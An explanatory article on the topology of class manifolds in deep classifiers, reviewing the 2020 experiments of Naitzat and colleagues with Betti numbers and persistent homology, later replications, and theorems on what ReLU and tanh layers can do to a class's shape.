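# Do deep classifiers simplify the topology of each class, layer by layer?

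## What is the topology of a class, and how is it measured?

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs, by passing each input through a sequence of simple operations called layers. Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as how many separate pieces it has and how many holes run through it. In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) examined what the layers do to the shape of a whole class. They reported that the numbers of pieces, loops and cavities in each class fall as the data pass through a well-trained network, and "nearly always reduce to their lowest possible values", which means one piece and no holes. They called a network well-trained if it made no errors on its training examples and erred on about 0.01% of new ones, a standard they could reach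 only on simulated data.

### Layers and the shape of a class

A layer takes a list of numbers x and computes Ax + b, where training has set the matrix A and the vector b. This step is called an affine map. The layer then applies an activation function, a fixed function of one variable, to every number in the result. Each number that comes out is the activation of one neuron, and the number of neurons is the layer's width. The activation function makes depth useful, because a stack of affine maps with nothing between them amounts to one affine map.

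Three activation functions matter for the claim. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Leaky ReLU, as Naitzat and colleagues used it, is max(x, 0.2x), which keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones to a fifth of their size. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped function that maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1. For example, if a layer of two neurons has an affine map that sends (x, y) to (x − y, x + y − 1), the point (1, 2) first becomes (−1, 2). ReLU then gives (0, 2), leaky ReLU gives (−0.2, 2), and tanh gives roughly (−0.76, 0.96).

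The whole classifier is a chain of such layers, f₁ to f_l, followed by a score function s that turns the last layer's numbers into a probability for each class:

ν = s ∘ f_l ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁

In the 2020 set-up there are two classes, and the score function s can separate them only with a flat boundary (a line in the plane, a hyperplane in higher dimensions). If the classes start out wrapped around each other, the layers before s have to move them so that a flat boundary can separate them. The claim about topology is about how the layers do this.

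The layers act on the class manifold, the set of all possible inputs of one class. A picture of 784 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and all possible pictures of a handwritten 3 form some region or surface in that space. A manifold is a space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough, and calling a class of pictures a manifold is an assumption. The first layer sends each point of the class manifold to a new point, and together the new points form the image of the class manifold at layer 1. Each later layer acts on the image from the layer before. The image lies in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons, so a layer of 15 neurons puts the class in a space of 15 dimensions. The question is what shape the class has at each layer.

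Other researchers have computed the topology of different things inside networks, and their results are easy to confuse with the topology of a class. A convolutional network, a kind designed for images, turns a photograph into grids of numbers called feature maps, and one can count the pieces and holes in each grid. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, turns a text into a cloud of points, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and this cloud also has a shape. Both shapes describe a single input, whereas each input is only one point in the class manifold. Naitzat and colleagues call it "misguided" to explain a network by following a single cat picture through the layers when the object of interest is the manifold of all cat pictures. For example, the hole in the middle of a handwritten 0 is part of that one drawing. Whether the class of zeros has a hole depends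 on how thousands of drawings lie relative to one another in 784 dimensions, so it can't be determined from any single drawing.

### Betti numbers

The Betti numbers of a space count its topological features by dimension. β0 is the number of connected pieces, β1 is the number of independent loops that cannot be shrunk to a point within the space, and β2 is the number of enclosed cavities. Higher Betti numbers count the analogous features in higher dimensions. The topological complexity, ω, is the sum of all the Betti numbers.

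| Shape | β0 | β1 | β2 | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Solid torus (a doughnut) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hollow torus (an inner tube) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The hollow torus has two loops, one around the central hole and one around the tube, and neither can be deformed into the other. A space is topologically trivial when β0 = 1 and every higher Betti number is zero, as for the disc. Such a space has the smallest ω possible for a nonempty space, and trivial topology is the end state in the 2020 claim.

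Betti numbers are a coarse description of a shape. A circle and a solid torus have the same Betti numbers. ω is coarser still, since two separate dots, a circle and a hollow sphere all have ω = 2. Betti numbers also depend only on the shape itself, not on how it sits in space. A ring has β1 = 1 whether it passes through another ring or lies alone. The Betti numbers of one class therefore don't show how that class is tangled up with another, even though the tangle is what makes the classification hard.

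### From a sample to a shape

Researchers can observe a class manifold only through a class point cloud, a finite sample of inputs from the class or of the activations they produce at some layer. A cloud of 1,000 points has 1,000 connected components (β0 = 1,000) and no holes, regardless of the manifold's shape. To estimate the manifold's topology, they have to join points that lie close together, which requires choosing a number that defines "close".

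The usual construction is the Vietoris–Rips complex. For a chosen scale ε, it has an edge between any two points at most ε apart, a filled triangle wherever three points are all within ε of one another, a solid tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on for larger groups. A computer can find the Betti numbers of this shape with linear algebra. Conventions for the scale vary. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, a survey by Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), takes ε to be the largest distance allowed, as above. The definition in the 2020 paper allows distances up to 2ε, although its account of the experiments treats the scale as the distance itself.

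Four points are enough to show the whole procedure. They lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 and diagonals of length √2, about 1.41.

While ε is below 1, no two corners are close enough to join, so the complex is four separate points, with β0 = 4 and β1 = 0.

At ε = 1 all four sides appear, joining the corners into a single piece and forming a closed loop. Any three corners include two that are diagonally opposite, at distance √2, so no triangle fills the loop in. Until ε reaches √2, the complex remains the outline of a square, with β0 = 1 and β1 = 1.

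At ε = √2 every pair of corners is within range, so the complex gains the two diagonals, all four triangles and the solid tetrahedron on the four corners. These fill the loop, so for this and all larger ε, β0 = 1 and every higher Betti number is zero.

The algebra gives the same answer without a picture. Define the boundary of an edge as its two end points and the boundary of a triangle as its three sides, and when adding boundaries together let anything that occurs twice cancel. A set of edges with no boundary left over is a cycle. Then β1 is the number of independent cycles minus the number of independent cycles that are boundaries of triangles. In general,

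βₖ = nullity(∂ₖ) − rank(∂ₖ₊₁)

where ∂ₖ is the matrix that takes each k-dimensional block to its boundary, the nullity counts independent cycles, and the rank of the next matrix up counts those that some higher block fills. For β0 every point counts as a cycle. Between 1 and √2 there are four points and four edges. Three of the edges have independent boundaries and the fourth adds nothing new, so ∂₁ has rank 3 and nullity 1. That gives β0 = 4 − 3 = 1, and since there are no triangles, β1 = 1 − 0 = 1. From √2 on there are six edges, so ∂₁ still has rank 3 but now has nullity 3. The four triangles supply three independent boundaries (the four boundaries together cancel out), and β1 = 3 − 3 = 0. The triangles by themselves would enclose a cavity, but the solid tetrahedron fills it, which leaves β2 = 1 − 1 = 0.

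Persistent homology records the scale at which each piece, loop or cavity appears and the scale at which it vanishes as ε grows from zero. The record is usually drawn as a barcode, a chart with ε running from left to right and one horizontal bar per feature. The square's barcode has five bars. Four of them represent pieces and start at 0. Three of these stop at 1, where the corners merge, and the fourth never ends. The fifth bar represents the loop and runs from 1 to √2. A vertical line at any scale crosses the bars of the features present at that scale, and counting those bars by type gives the Betti numbers. At 0.5 the line crosses four piece bars, at 1.2 one piece bar and the loop bar, and at 2 a single piece bar.

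Keeping the whole record is useful because long bars are better evidence than short ones. The square's loop lasts from 1 to 1.41, which is weak evidence of a circle, as expected from four points. A hundred points spaced evenly around the circle through the same corners give a loop bar from about 0.04 to about 1.24. The barcode is also less sensitive to noise. If every corner of the square shifts by at most 0.01, no distance changes by more than 0.02, and neither end of the loop's bar moves by more than that. Betti numbers alone don't have this stability. A pinprick in a hollow sphere opens the cavity and changes β2 from 1 to 0. Naitzat and colleagues note that one would still expect a long bar for the cavity and a short one for the pinprick in the barcode of a dense sample from the pricked sphere.

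### True and measured Betti numbers

The true Betti numbers of the pricked sphere, those of the space itself, include β2 = 0, meaning it has no cavities. Its measured Betti numbers, computed from a sample with a chosen distance and scale, will probably include β2 = 1. The same gap exists for class manifolds, but usually only the measured numbers are known. In the 2020 paper, β(M) stands for the estimated numbers, so its statements about falling Betti numbers are primarily about measured ones.

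The Betti numbers computed from a sample provably match those of the manifold under two conditions, according to a theorem that the paper cites. Every point of the manifold must lie within ε/2 of a sampled point, and ε must stay below a bound that depends on how the manifold curves. Balls of radius ε around the sampled points then merge into a shape with the same Betti numbers as the manifold. An experimenter can arrange both conditions for a simulated class but cannot even check them for photographs. Naitzat and colleagues note that researchers took many years to work out the topology of a collection of high-contrast patches from natural images, each only 3 by 3 pixels. The researchers concluded that it was a Klein bottle, a closed surface that cannot fit into three dimensions without passing through itself, though there is still some debate about whether they were right. Naitzat and colleagues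 expect the topology of the manifold of cat images to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future.

How much the scale matters is easiest to see at the input, before any layer has acted. In the April 2020 preprint of their paper, Naitzat and colleagues measured the class of handwritten zeros from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 digit images, after reducing each image to the 50 numbers that capture most of the variation. At a scale of 1.5 the topological complexity came out at 525. At 2.5 it was 6, and at 3.5 it was 1. The points were the same each time. Someone who had looked only at the largest scale would have called the class topologically trivial from the start, with nothing left for a network to simplify. (The sum also stopped at β2, so holes of higher dimension would not have counted at any scale.)

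### Which distance?

The scale ε is a limit on distance, so its meaning depends on how one measures distance. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. It is the natural choice for a single cloud, but it makes layers hard to compare. If two activations differ by 0.1 in every coordinate, they are about 0.22 apart in a layer of five neurons and about 0.71 apart in a layer of fifty. At ε = 0.5 the complex joins the first pair but not the second, even though the difference per neuron is the same. Layers of equal width can also be hard to compare, because layers stretch and shrink distances. If a layer halved all distances, the unit square would become one with sides of 0.5 and diagonals of 0.71, and at ε = 0.8 the measured Betti numbers would drop from (4, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) even though the topology had not changed.

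For this reason the 2020 study used graph geodesic distance. In the graph, edges join each point to its k nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. The geodesic distance between two points is the smallest number of edges on a path between them. Every edge counts as one step, whatever its length, so rescaling the whole cloud doesn't change the distances, and a step means the same thing whether the layer has five neurons or fifty. Since path lengths are whole numbers, the scale of 2.5 that Naitzat and colleagues chose for their simulated data means "at most two steps".

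Stretching a square into a rectangle can change the loop's bar under Euclidean distance but not under graph geodesic distance with k = 2. If the unit square becomes a 3 by 1 rectangle, the loop under Euclidean distance appears at 3 and vanishes at √10, about 3.16. Its bar shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16 and looks more like noise, even though the rectangle's outline is still a loop. Under graph geodesic distance with k = 2, the neighbours of each corner are the two corners next to it, and opposite corners are two steps apart. The loop's bar therefore runs from 1 to 2 for the square and for any other rectangle.

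The drawback is that we must choose a second number, k. With k = 1, the corners of the 3-by-1 rectangle split into two pairs that no path connects, and β0 stays at 2 however large the scale. With k = 3, every corner is a neighbour of every other, and the loop never appears. Both results are wrong if the four points came from a circle, and we can't tell from the four points alone which k is right.

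### Why the computation is expensive

Computing Betti numbers is demanding because a complex can contain so many building blocks. A cloud of n points has up to n(n − 1)/2 edges, and the possible triangles and tetrahedra grow with the third and fourth powers of n. For 1,000 points, the upper limits are about 166 million triangles and 41 billion tetrahedra, and finding β2 requires the tetrahedra. The amount of computation grows roughly as the number of blocks to the power 2.38. In the worst case, doubling the sample multiplies the possible tetrahedra by about 16 and the computation by about 700. A small ε keeps the actual counts far below these limits, and there are ways to thin out a complex without changing its topology, but the computation still grows quickly with the number of points. This makes the theorem about dense samples hard to apply, because the extra points that would make a measurement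 trustworthy also make it impractical to compute.

In the 2020 experiments, training one of the small networks took at most 10 minutes. But computing one Betti number of one cloud took from a few tens of seconds for a layer of five neurons to about half an hour for a layer of fifty, and the persistent homology needed to choose k and ε for a single cloud took more than 80 minutes. Because training is random, each measurement also has to be repeated over many networks to be meaningful. Naitzat and colleagues therefore computed homology on smaller samples than they trained on (2,600 points instead of 7,800 for their simplest data set), and considered it largely infeasible to analyze standard image collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet directly. For the simulated classes, whose true Betti numbers they knew, they ran persistent homology only once, at the input, and used the resulting k and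 ε for every layer.

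## What did the original experiments find?

Naitzat and colleagues ran most of their experiments on classes they had simulated. Measuring these at a single scale took little enough computation that they could cover more than a thousand networks. They ran far fewer tests on real data, using them only to check whether the simulated results also held there.

### Three simulated data sets

The simulated data sets, D-I, D-II and D-III, each contain two classes, a and b. The classes come close to each other but never touch, so a perfect classifier exists. Each class has many pieces or many holes, and the classes surround or thread through each other, so any boundary between them must also have a complicated topology.

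D-I is two-dimensional. Class a is nine discs, and class b is a larger disc with nine holes, in which the discs sit. The other two data sets are three-dimensional. D-II has nine pairs of solid tori, each pair linked like rings in a chain, with one torus from class a and one from class b. D-III has nine units, each with a ball of class b inside a spherical shell of class a, which is inside a larger shell of class b.

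| Data set | Class a | (β0, β1, β2) of a | Class b | (β0, β1, β2) of b | Points for training | Points for homology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | Nine discs | (9, 0, 0) | One disc with nine holes | (1, 9, 0) | 7,800 | 2,600 |
| D-II | Nine solid tori | (9, 9, 0) | Nine solid tori | (9, 9, 0) | 45,000 | 11,250 |
| D-III | Nine shells | (9, 0, 9) | Nine shells and nine balls | (18, 0, 9) | 37,800 | 9,450 |

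Pulling all nine pairs of D-II apart would leave both classes with Betti numbers (9, 9, 0), so Betti numbers don't detect the links. Linking numbers, which *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) studies, can detect links because they depend on how the shapes sit in the surrounding space. The 2020 experiment therefore shows what happens to the loops of D-II, and only indirectly what happens to the links.

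### Which networks they measured

The networks had between four and ten layers, most of them fifteen neurons wide, with tanh, leaky ReLU or ReLU as the activation function. Naitzat and colleagues trained them for up to 18,000 passes through the data and measured only those that reached near-perfect accuracy. They collected at least 30 successful networks for each architecture.

The researchers write that they trained "tens of thousands" of networks to near-zero error, but they list only 1,286, across 41 combinations of data set, activation function and layer widths. Those networks have roughly 10,000 layers in total, which fits their statement that they ran more than 10,000 homology computations on simulated data. This is still a lot of evidence by the standards of this subject, given how long each computation took.

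The experiments measured only successful networks and didn't compare them with untrained or badly trained networks of the same shape. They therefore can't show how much of the fall in Betti numbers is due to training and how much would occur in any stack of such layers.

Training also continued until the outputs were close to 0 or 1 for nearly every input. Class a then ends up in a small region at one end of the range, so finding a single piece there would not be surprising. Naitzat and colleagues anticipate this point. They write that their claim is also about how a network collapses each class to one piece, and the evidence for that is in the intermediate layers.

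### How they measured each layer

Naitzat and colleagues chose the number of neighbours k and the scale ε using the input data, whose topology they knew. With ε set to 1, they varied k until the complex had the correct number of pieces. They then fixed k and varied ε until the numbers of loops and cavities were also correct. If a range of values worked, they took the one nearest the middle. This gave k = 14 for D-I and k = 35 for D-II and D-III, with ε = 2.5 for all three.

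Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, later arrived at the same k for D-I by a different method. They drew 1,000 random subsets, each containing a quarter of the points, and for each subset raised k from 1 until the nine discs appeared as nine separate pieces. The k at which this happened was most often 14.

Naitzat and colleagues kept k and ε fixed from then on. At each layer of every network, they built a new neighbour graph from the sampled points' activations, joined every group of points that were all within two steps of each other, and computed the Betti numbers of the result. They then averaged these numbers over the networks with the same architecture.

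Once ε is at least 1, any two points connected by a chain of edges belong to the same piece of the complex, so β0 is the number of separate pieces in the neighbour graph. In D-I, β0 drops from nine to eight when two discs come so close together that some point in one has a point in the other among its 14 nearest neighbours.

A network can remove a loop from the measurement by squeezing it until it takes only a few steps to go round. For example, in a ring where each point has an edge only to the next point on either side, the complex at ε = 2.5 has β1 = 1 with seven points but β1 = 0 with six. With six points, any three alternate points are two steps from one another, and the extra triangles fill the loop.

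Neither event requires the network to map two different points to the same place, so it is debatable whether either should count as a change of topology. The procedure does, however, give the correct numbers at the input.

### The fall on simulated data

In the paper's smallest example, Naitzat and colleagues trained a ReLU network to pick out five discs in a square. The network has only three neurons per layer, so one can plot the activations and see the pieces. The discs still formed five pieces after layer 2, four after layers 3 through 5, two after layer 6, and one after layer 7. They never had any holes, so the class was topologically trivial from layer 7 on.

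In the main experiments on D-I, Naitzat and colleagues plotted β0 for every run of the ten-layer, fifteen-neuron networks, with 30 runs for each activation function. β0 fell clearly across the layers for all three activation functions, and runs with the same function followed similar paths. The tanh networks varied the most. In some of them, β0 rose from one layer to the next before falling again, so the decrease is a trend over the whole network and doesn't hold at every layer.

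D-II and D-III showed the same pattern as D-I. The numbers of pieces, loops and cavities all fell across the layers, and they fell fastest in ReLU networks. The graphs for D-II and D-III show averages with a band of half a standard deviation on either side. A full standard deviation is more common, so individual runs vary more than a quick look at the graphs suggests.

The loops of D-II took the most layers to remove. Some remained after many layers, especially in the tanh networks, where they outlasted every other feature in the three data sets. D-II starts with nine pieces and nine loops, but the network reduces their numbers at different speeds, which a summary of only the first and last layers would miss.

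The paper's main claim is about both classes, and its method can measure both, but every measured curve, table and barcode is for class a. The results leave out class b, which includes the holed disc with nine loops in D-I and the mixture of shells and balls in D-III. There is no particular reason to expect class b to behave differently, but readers can't check this from the paper.

Two other groups have since obtained the same kind of curve. Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, reran the analysis on all three data sets, using 7,800, 7,500 and 8,000 points. The Betti numbers again fell quickly, although he disputes what the fall means. He also followed only one class.

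Shaw and colleagues used D-I to compare ordinary networks with predictive coding networks. A predictive coding network adjusts its activations repeatedly, rather than computing them in a single forward pass, to reduce the mismatch between each layer and what the next layer up predicts for it. It can also run in reverse to reconstruct an input from a class label. They trained 30 networks of each architecture, all with eight hidden layers, to at least 99.9% accuracy, and tracked the nine discs with k = 14 and ε = 2.5. The discs merged in both kinds of network, on average 3.6 layers later in the predictive coding networks. The merging therefore seems less likely to be specific to one training method, since it also happened in networks that have to reconstruct their inputs, which might have kept the discs apart throughout.

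These repetitions are good evidence that the measured fall is reproducible, but weaker evidence that the measured numbers are accurate, because both groups used the same data sets and the same kind of measurement. If the neighbour graph is inaccurate at later layers, it would distort all the results in the same way.

### Handwritten zeros

For real data, Naitzat and colleagues could no longer fit k and ε to a known answer, so they computed persistent homology at every layer over a range of scales. This took so much computation that they used only one architecture, with ten layers of ten neurons and an output layer of two. They also lowered the training standard to between 95% and 98% accuracy on new examples. Real classes may overlap, and if they do, no network can fully separate them, so the set-up behind the simulated experiments no longer holds exactly.

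Naitzat and colleagues chose the four data sets because they have real-valued entries and networks can learn them to high accuracy. They wanted to confirm that topological complexity falls through the layers, and that it falls faster with ReLU than with tanh.

MNIST was the largest of the four. The 50 numbers that represent each image are its leading principal components, which are its positions along the 50 directions in which the images vary most. The digits remain readable, but the network and the homology computation both start from these numbers, so any topology the class had in the discarded directions is lost before layer 1.

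They also turned the ten digits into a two-class problem, with one digit as class a and the other nine as class b. They trained on 60,000 images and computed homology on a third of the remaining 10,000. About one MNIST image in ten is a zero, so the point cloud for the zeros probably had only 300 to 350 points in 50 dimensions. For comparison, they used 2,600 points for the flat discs of D-I.

The table gives the topological complexity ω of the class of zeros, counted up to cavities, at the input and after each layer.

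| Layer | tanh, ε = 1.5 | leaky ReLU, ε = 1.5 | ReLU, ε = 1.5 | tanh, ε = 2.5 | leaky ReLU, ε = 2.5 | ReLU, ε = 2.5 | tanh, ε = 3.5 | leaky ReLU, ε = 3.5 | ReLU, ε = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 525 | 525 | 525 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 408 | 340 | 199 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 356 | 182 | 106 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 266 | 108 | 27 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
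| 4 | 233 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 145 | 16 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 156 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 88 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

At ε = 1.5, ω shows the "unmistakable reduction" that Naitzat and colleagues describe. With ReLU, it drops from 525 to 199 in the first layer and reaches 1 at layer 6. With leaky ReLU, it reaches 1 at layer 8. With tanh, it falls only to 9 by the last layer, so the zeros never become topologically trivial at that scale.

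The results at the other scales are less clear. At ε = 2.5, ω starts at 6. With tanh it falls to 1 at layer 3, climbs to 14 at layer 5 and ends at 4. With ReLU it falls to 2, returns to 6 for two layers and then settles at 1. At ε = 3.5, ω starts at 1, so there is nothing to simplify, and the only change in the three columns is a rise to 3 in the last tanh layer. Each cell holds one number with no spread over training runs, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller changes are meaningful.

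The scales 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 suggest that distance is again measured in steps along a neighbour graph, although the paper gives no value of k for MNIST. If so, the three scales correspond to distances of at most one, two and three steps, and the number of connected pieces is the same at each scale. There must then be only one piece at the input, because ω is 1 at the largest scale. The other 524 features at ε = 1.5 would be loops and cavities. On this reading, the networks removed holes from the class of zeros but had no pieces to merge, which is quite different from what happened to the nine discs of D-I.

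Shaw and colleagues also tracked the MNIST zeros, using Euclidean distance divided by the largest distance in each layer, and found that the number of pieces did fall. They examined scales from 0.1 to 0.9 but concentrated on 0.2 and 0.3. Below that range the zeros were in fragments at most layers, and above it they quickly joined into one piece. They used predictive coding networks that were much wider, with up to 512 neurons per layer, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. But in both experiments, the number of pieces falls only within a limited range of scales.

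### Pulsars, banknotes and motors

The remaining three data sets are lists of measurements, not images. On these, Naitzat and colleagues compared tanh with ReLU and published barcodes for layers 1, 5 and 10. They computed results for the other layers too, but the earliest published barcodes describe the first layer's output, so they don't show the class at the input.

The pulsar data come from a radio survey of 17,898 stars. Each star has eight numbers that summarise its signal and a label for whether it is a pulsar, a star whose radio emission reaches the earth in pulses. Naitzat and colleagues sampled 1,639 pulsars and 1,639 other stars, trained networks on 80% of the sample and computed barcodes for the pulsars in the rest, after discarding outliers. The barcodes became simpler from layer to layer, more so with ReLU than with tanh.

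The banknote data describe 1,372 genuine and forged notes by four statistics computed from images of their surface. With 600 notes of each kind and the same 80–20 split, about 120 genuine notes would have been available for the homology computation. Both activation functions removed all the loops and cavities. ReLU also joined the genuine notes into one piece, but with tanh they remained in two pieces.

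The motor data consist of 58,509 entries, each with 49 measurements derived from the electric currents in a drive motor, and the task is to identify the type of fault. Naitzat and colleagues again reduced the problem to one type against the other eleven. They used 5,300 entries from each of the two classes and reported the same pattern as for the pulsars and banknotes.

At face value, these results support the simulated ones, but they are much weaker evidence because they come from one architecture and small point clouds, and the true topology isn't known, so the measurements can't be checked against it. The "mild caveats" that Naitzat and colleagues attach to the real-data results seem too weak, particularly for the banknote data, where only about a hundred points represent a whole class.

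### What they concluded

Naitzat and colleagues concluded that deep networks work by changing topology, gradually simplifying entangled classes until a flat boundary can separate them. In their April 2020 preprint, they wrote that there was "invariably a vast reduction" in the Betti numbers of both classes. The journal version, published that August, is slightly more cautious and drops "invariably". Both versions add that the numbers nearly always reach their lowest possible values. That is a fair description of the ReLU results, but the tanh networks did not reach those values on either the handwritten zeros or the banknotes.

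They also concluded that ReLU simplifies topology faster than tanh, and that deep networks spread the simplification over their layers differently from shallow ones. They offered these findings as explanations of why ReLU tends to perform better in practice and why depth helps. The simulated experiments can't establish the link to performance, because every network in them met the same standard of near-perfect accuracy, including the tanh networks that simplified topology slowly.

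They said explicitly that they were speculating about how the layers bring about the change. They suggested that ReLU folds space, that layers wider than the input provide extra dimensions for moving the data, and that depth acts like time, since a large change may need a long sequence of small operations.

Their example of folding uses two concentric circles, one for each class. No continuous, reversible transformation of the plane can make a straight line separate them. But the map (x, y) ↦ (|x|, |y|) folds the plane onto one quarter of itself and turns each circle into a quarter arc, which has no loop. If the outer radius is more than √2 times the inner one, a straight line then separates the arcs. ReLU neurons can compute this fold because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). They also suggest lifting the circles into three dimensions and separating them there.

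A second sketch turns the surface of a doughnut into the surface of a croissant, which is topologically a sphere. Pinching the tube shut at one point removes a loop, pinching it at a second point divides the inside into two cavities, and folding one half onto the other leaves a single closed surface. The Betti numbers go from (1, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 1), then (1, 1, 2), and finally (1, 0, 1), so the topological complexity ω falls from 4 to 3, rises back to 4, and then falls to 2. Even in this idealised case, ω increases at one step on the way to a simpler shape.

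## What can a layer do to the topology of a class?

Naitzat and colleagues explain the fall in Betti numbers as a change of topology, which ReLU layers can cause but tanh layers can't, except through rounding errors. The mathematics supports only part of this explanation. A layer can change the topology of a class only by merging points, sending two different points of the class to the same place. Whether it merges points depends on its width and affine map as well as its activation function.

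### Layers that merge no points

A layer that merges no two points of a class is injective on that class. Layers are also continuous, so nearby inputs give nearby outputs. If its inverse on the image is continuous too, the layer is a homeomorphism from the class to its image, so the class keeps the same Betti numbers.

A continuous injective map can have a discontinuous inverse. For example, the map t ↦ (cos t, sin t) wraps the interval [0, 2π) once around a circle. No two points map to the same place, but the image has a loop that the interval lacks. Points just below 2π map close to the image of 0, so the inverse jumps there.

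The jump is possible only because the interval lacks an end point. A set in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points. A continuous injective map on a compact set has a continuous inverse. Suppose the inverse were not continuous. Then there would be points x₁, x₂, … in the set that stay away from some point x while their images converge to the image of x. Because the set is compact, some of these points converge to another point y of the set. By continuity, y has the same image as x, which contradicts injectivity.

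A layer that is injective on a compact class manifold therefore changes none of its Betti numbers. Beshkov proves that a whole ReLU network is likewise a homeomorphism from a compact manifold onto its image exactly when it is injective on that manifold. Compactness is a mild assumption here, because the simulated discs, tori and shells are compact if they include their surfaces, and pixel values are bounded.

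Injectivity matters only on the class itself. A layer can merge many points elsewhere in its input space without changing the class's topology.

### Pieces can merge but not split

Each layer is a continuous map, so it sends connected sets to connected sets, and the image of nine pieces has at most nine pieces. The true β0 of a class can therefore fall or stay the same from layer to layer, but it can't rise. Two compact pieces merge only if a point of one and a point of the other land on exactly the same point. The nine discs of D-I need at least eight such coincidences to become one piece.

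The rises in measured β0 in some of the tanh networks trained on D-I must therefore be measurement errors. Either the neighbour graph had joined two discs that were still separate, or a layer had stretched one disc so far that the graph no longer connected all of its points.

No such rule holds for loops. Take a circle of radius 1 around the origin and cut a gap in its lower left quarter. What remains is a bent interval, with β0 = 1 and β1 = 0. Now apply ReLU to both coordinates:

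- The upper right quarter stays where it is.
- The upper left quarter flattens onto the vertical axis, and the lower right quarter onto the horizontal axis.
- Whatever is left of the lower left quarter goes to the origin.

The image is the outline of a quarter disc, a closed loop. ReLU has glued the two ends of the interval together, raising β1 from 0 to 1. Merging points can therefore make the topology of a class either simpler or more complicated.

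### Olah's theorem and the disc in a ring

Christopher Olah treated layers as homeomorphisms in a 2014 blog post, *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, which Naitzat and colleagues credit as the inspiration for their 2020 experiments. He proved that a tanh layer with as many outputs as inputs is a homeomorphism if its weight matrix is invertible.

To prove this, we undo the layer one step at a time. The function tanh is strictly increasing, so we can recover each number from its tanh. Subtracting b undoes the shift, and the inverse matrix undoes the multiplication. Each step is continuous in both directions, so the layer is a homeomorphism onto its image, and so is any stack of such layers. The condition on the matrix is easy to meet, because a square matrix with random entries is invertible with probability 1.

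Olah then used the theorem to show that some data sets need wide layers. In his example, class A is a disc of radius 1/3 in the plane, and class B is a ring around it, between radii 2/3 and 1. He claimed that a network of any depth needs at least one layer with three or more neurons to classify them perfectly.

His argument for a network with two neurons per layer has two cases. In the first, every matrix is invertible. The layers then turn a circle that lies inside B and goes around A into another closed curve, with the image of A still inside. A straight line that separated the classes would have the whole curve on one side, and everything the curve encloses, including the image of A, would be on that side too.

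If one of the matrices is not invertible, it flattens the plane along some direction. Any line in that direction that passes through A also crosses B, so the matrix merges points of A with points of B, and no later layer can separate them. When Olah trained a network with two hidden neurons on this data set, it got stuck at about 80% accuracy.

With a third neuron, the problem becomes easy. The network can lift the disc out of the plane of the ring and pass a flat boundary between them. The extra width lets it separate the classes without merging points or changing their topology, so the ring can keep its hole.

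The limit also holds for ReLU layers, even though they aren't injective. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim prove it for every continuous monotonic activation function, which includes ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh. An increasing function can make two numbers equal, but it never reverses their order. So if each point slides in a straight line from its position before the activation to its position after it, a point of A and a point of B can meet on the way only if they also end in the same place, in which case the network has already failed to separate the classes. If no such points meet, a surrounded class stays surrounded.

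Ren and Lim prove the same for linked classes, such as two linked rings in three dimensions. In their trials, ReLU networks of width 3 never classified more than 92.8% of new points on such rings correctly, whereas the best networks with GELU, an activation function that dips before it rises, reached 100%. Residual connections and attention also avoid the limit. A width one greater than the dimension of the data is always enough to remove the limit. The fifteen-neuron networks of the 2020 experiments were therefore more than wide enough to separate the linked tori of D-II, whichever activation function they used.

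ReLU can thus merge the pieces of a class and fill its holes, yet still be unable to free that class from another one.

Olah has since become less optimistic about the approach. In a May 2025 comment on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an essay based on his post, he wrote that he had found the topological view useful in places but hadn't "gotten that much traction out of it" after a decade of trying to understand networks.

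### Does tanh merge points only by rounding?

Tanh networks also showed falling Betti numbers in the 2020 experiments, which needs an explanation if tanh layers are homeomorphisms. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the fall to rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it replaces tanh(x) by exactly 1 once the true value is close enough to 1:

- tanh_δ(x) = 1 if tanh(x) > 1 − δ
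- tanh_δ(x) = −1 if tanh(x) < −1 + δ
- tanh_δ(x) = tanh(x), to within the computer's precision, otherwise

Here δ is the unit roundoff, which measures the precision of the arithmetic. Naitzat and colleagues give δ = 2⁻⁵⁴ for double precision and 2⁻⁹ for a common 16-bit format. For large x, 1 − tanh(x) is about 2e^(−2x), so the computer rounds tanh(x) to 1 when x exceeds about 19 in double precision and about 3.5 in the 16-bit format. All larger inputs give the same output, so tanh_δ is not injective. They suspect that this may also be why networks often work surprisingly well in low precision.

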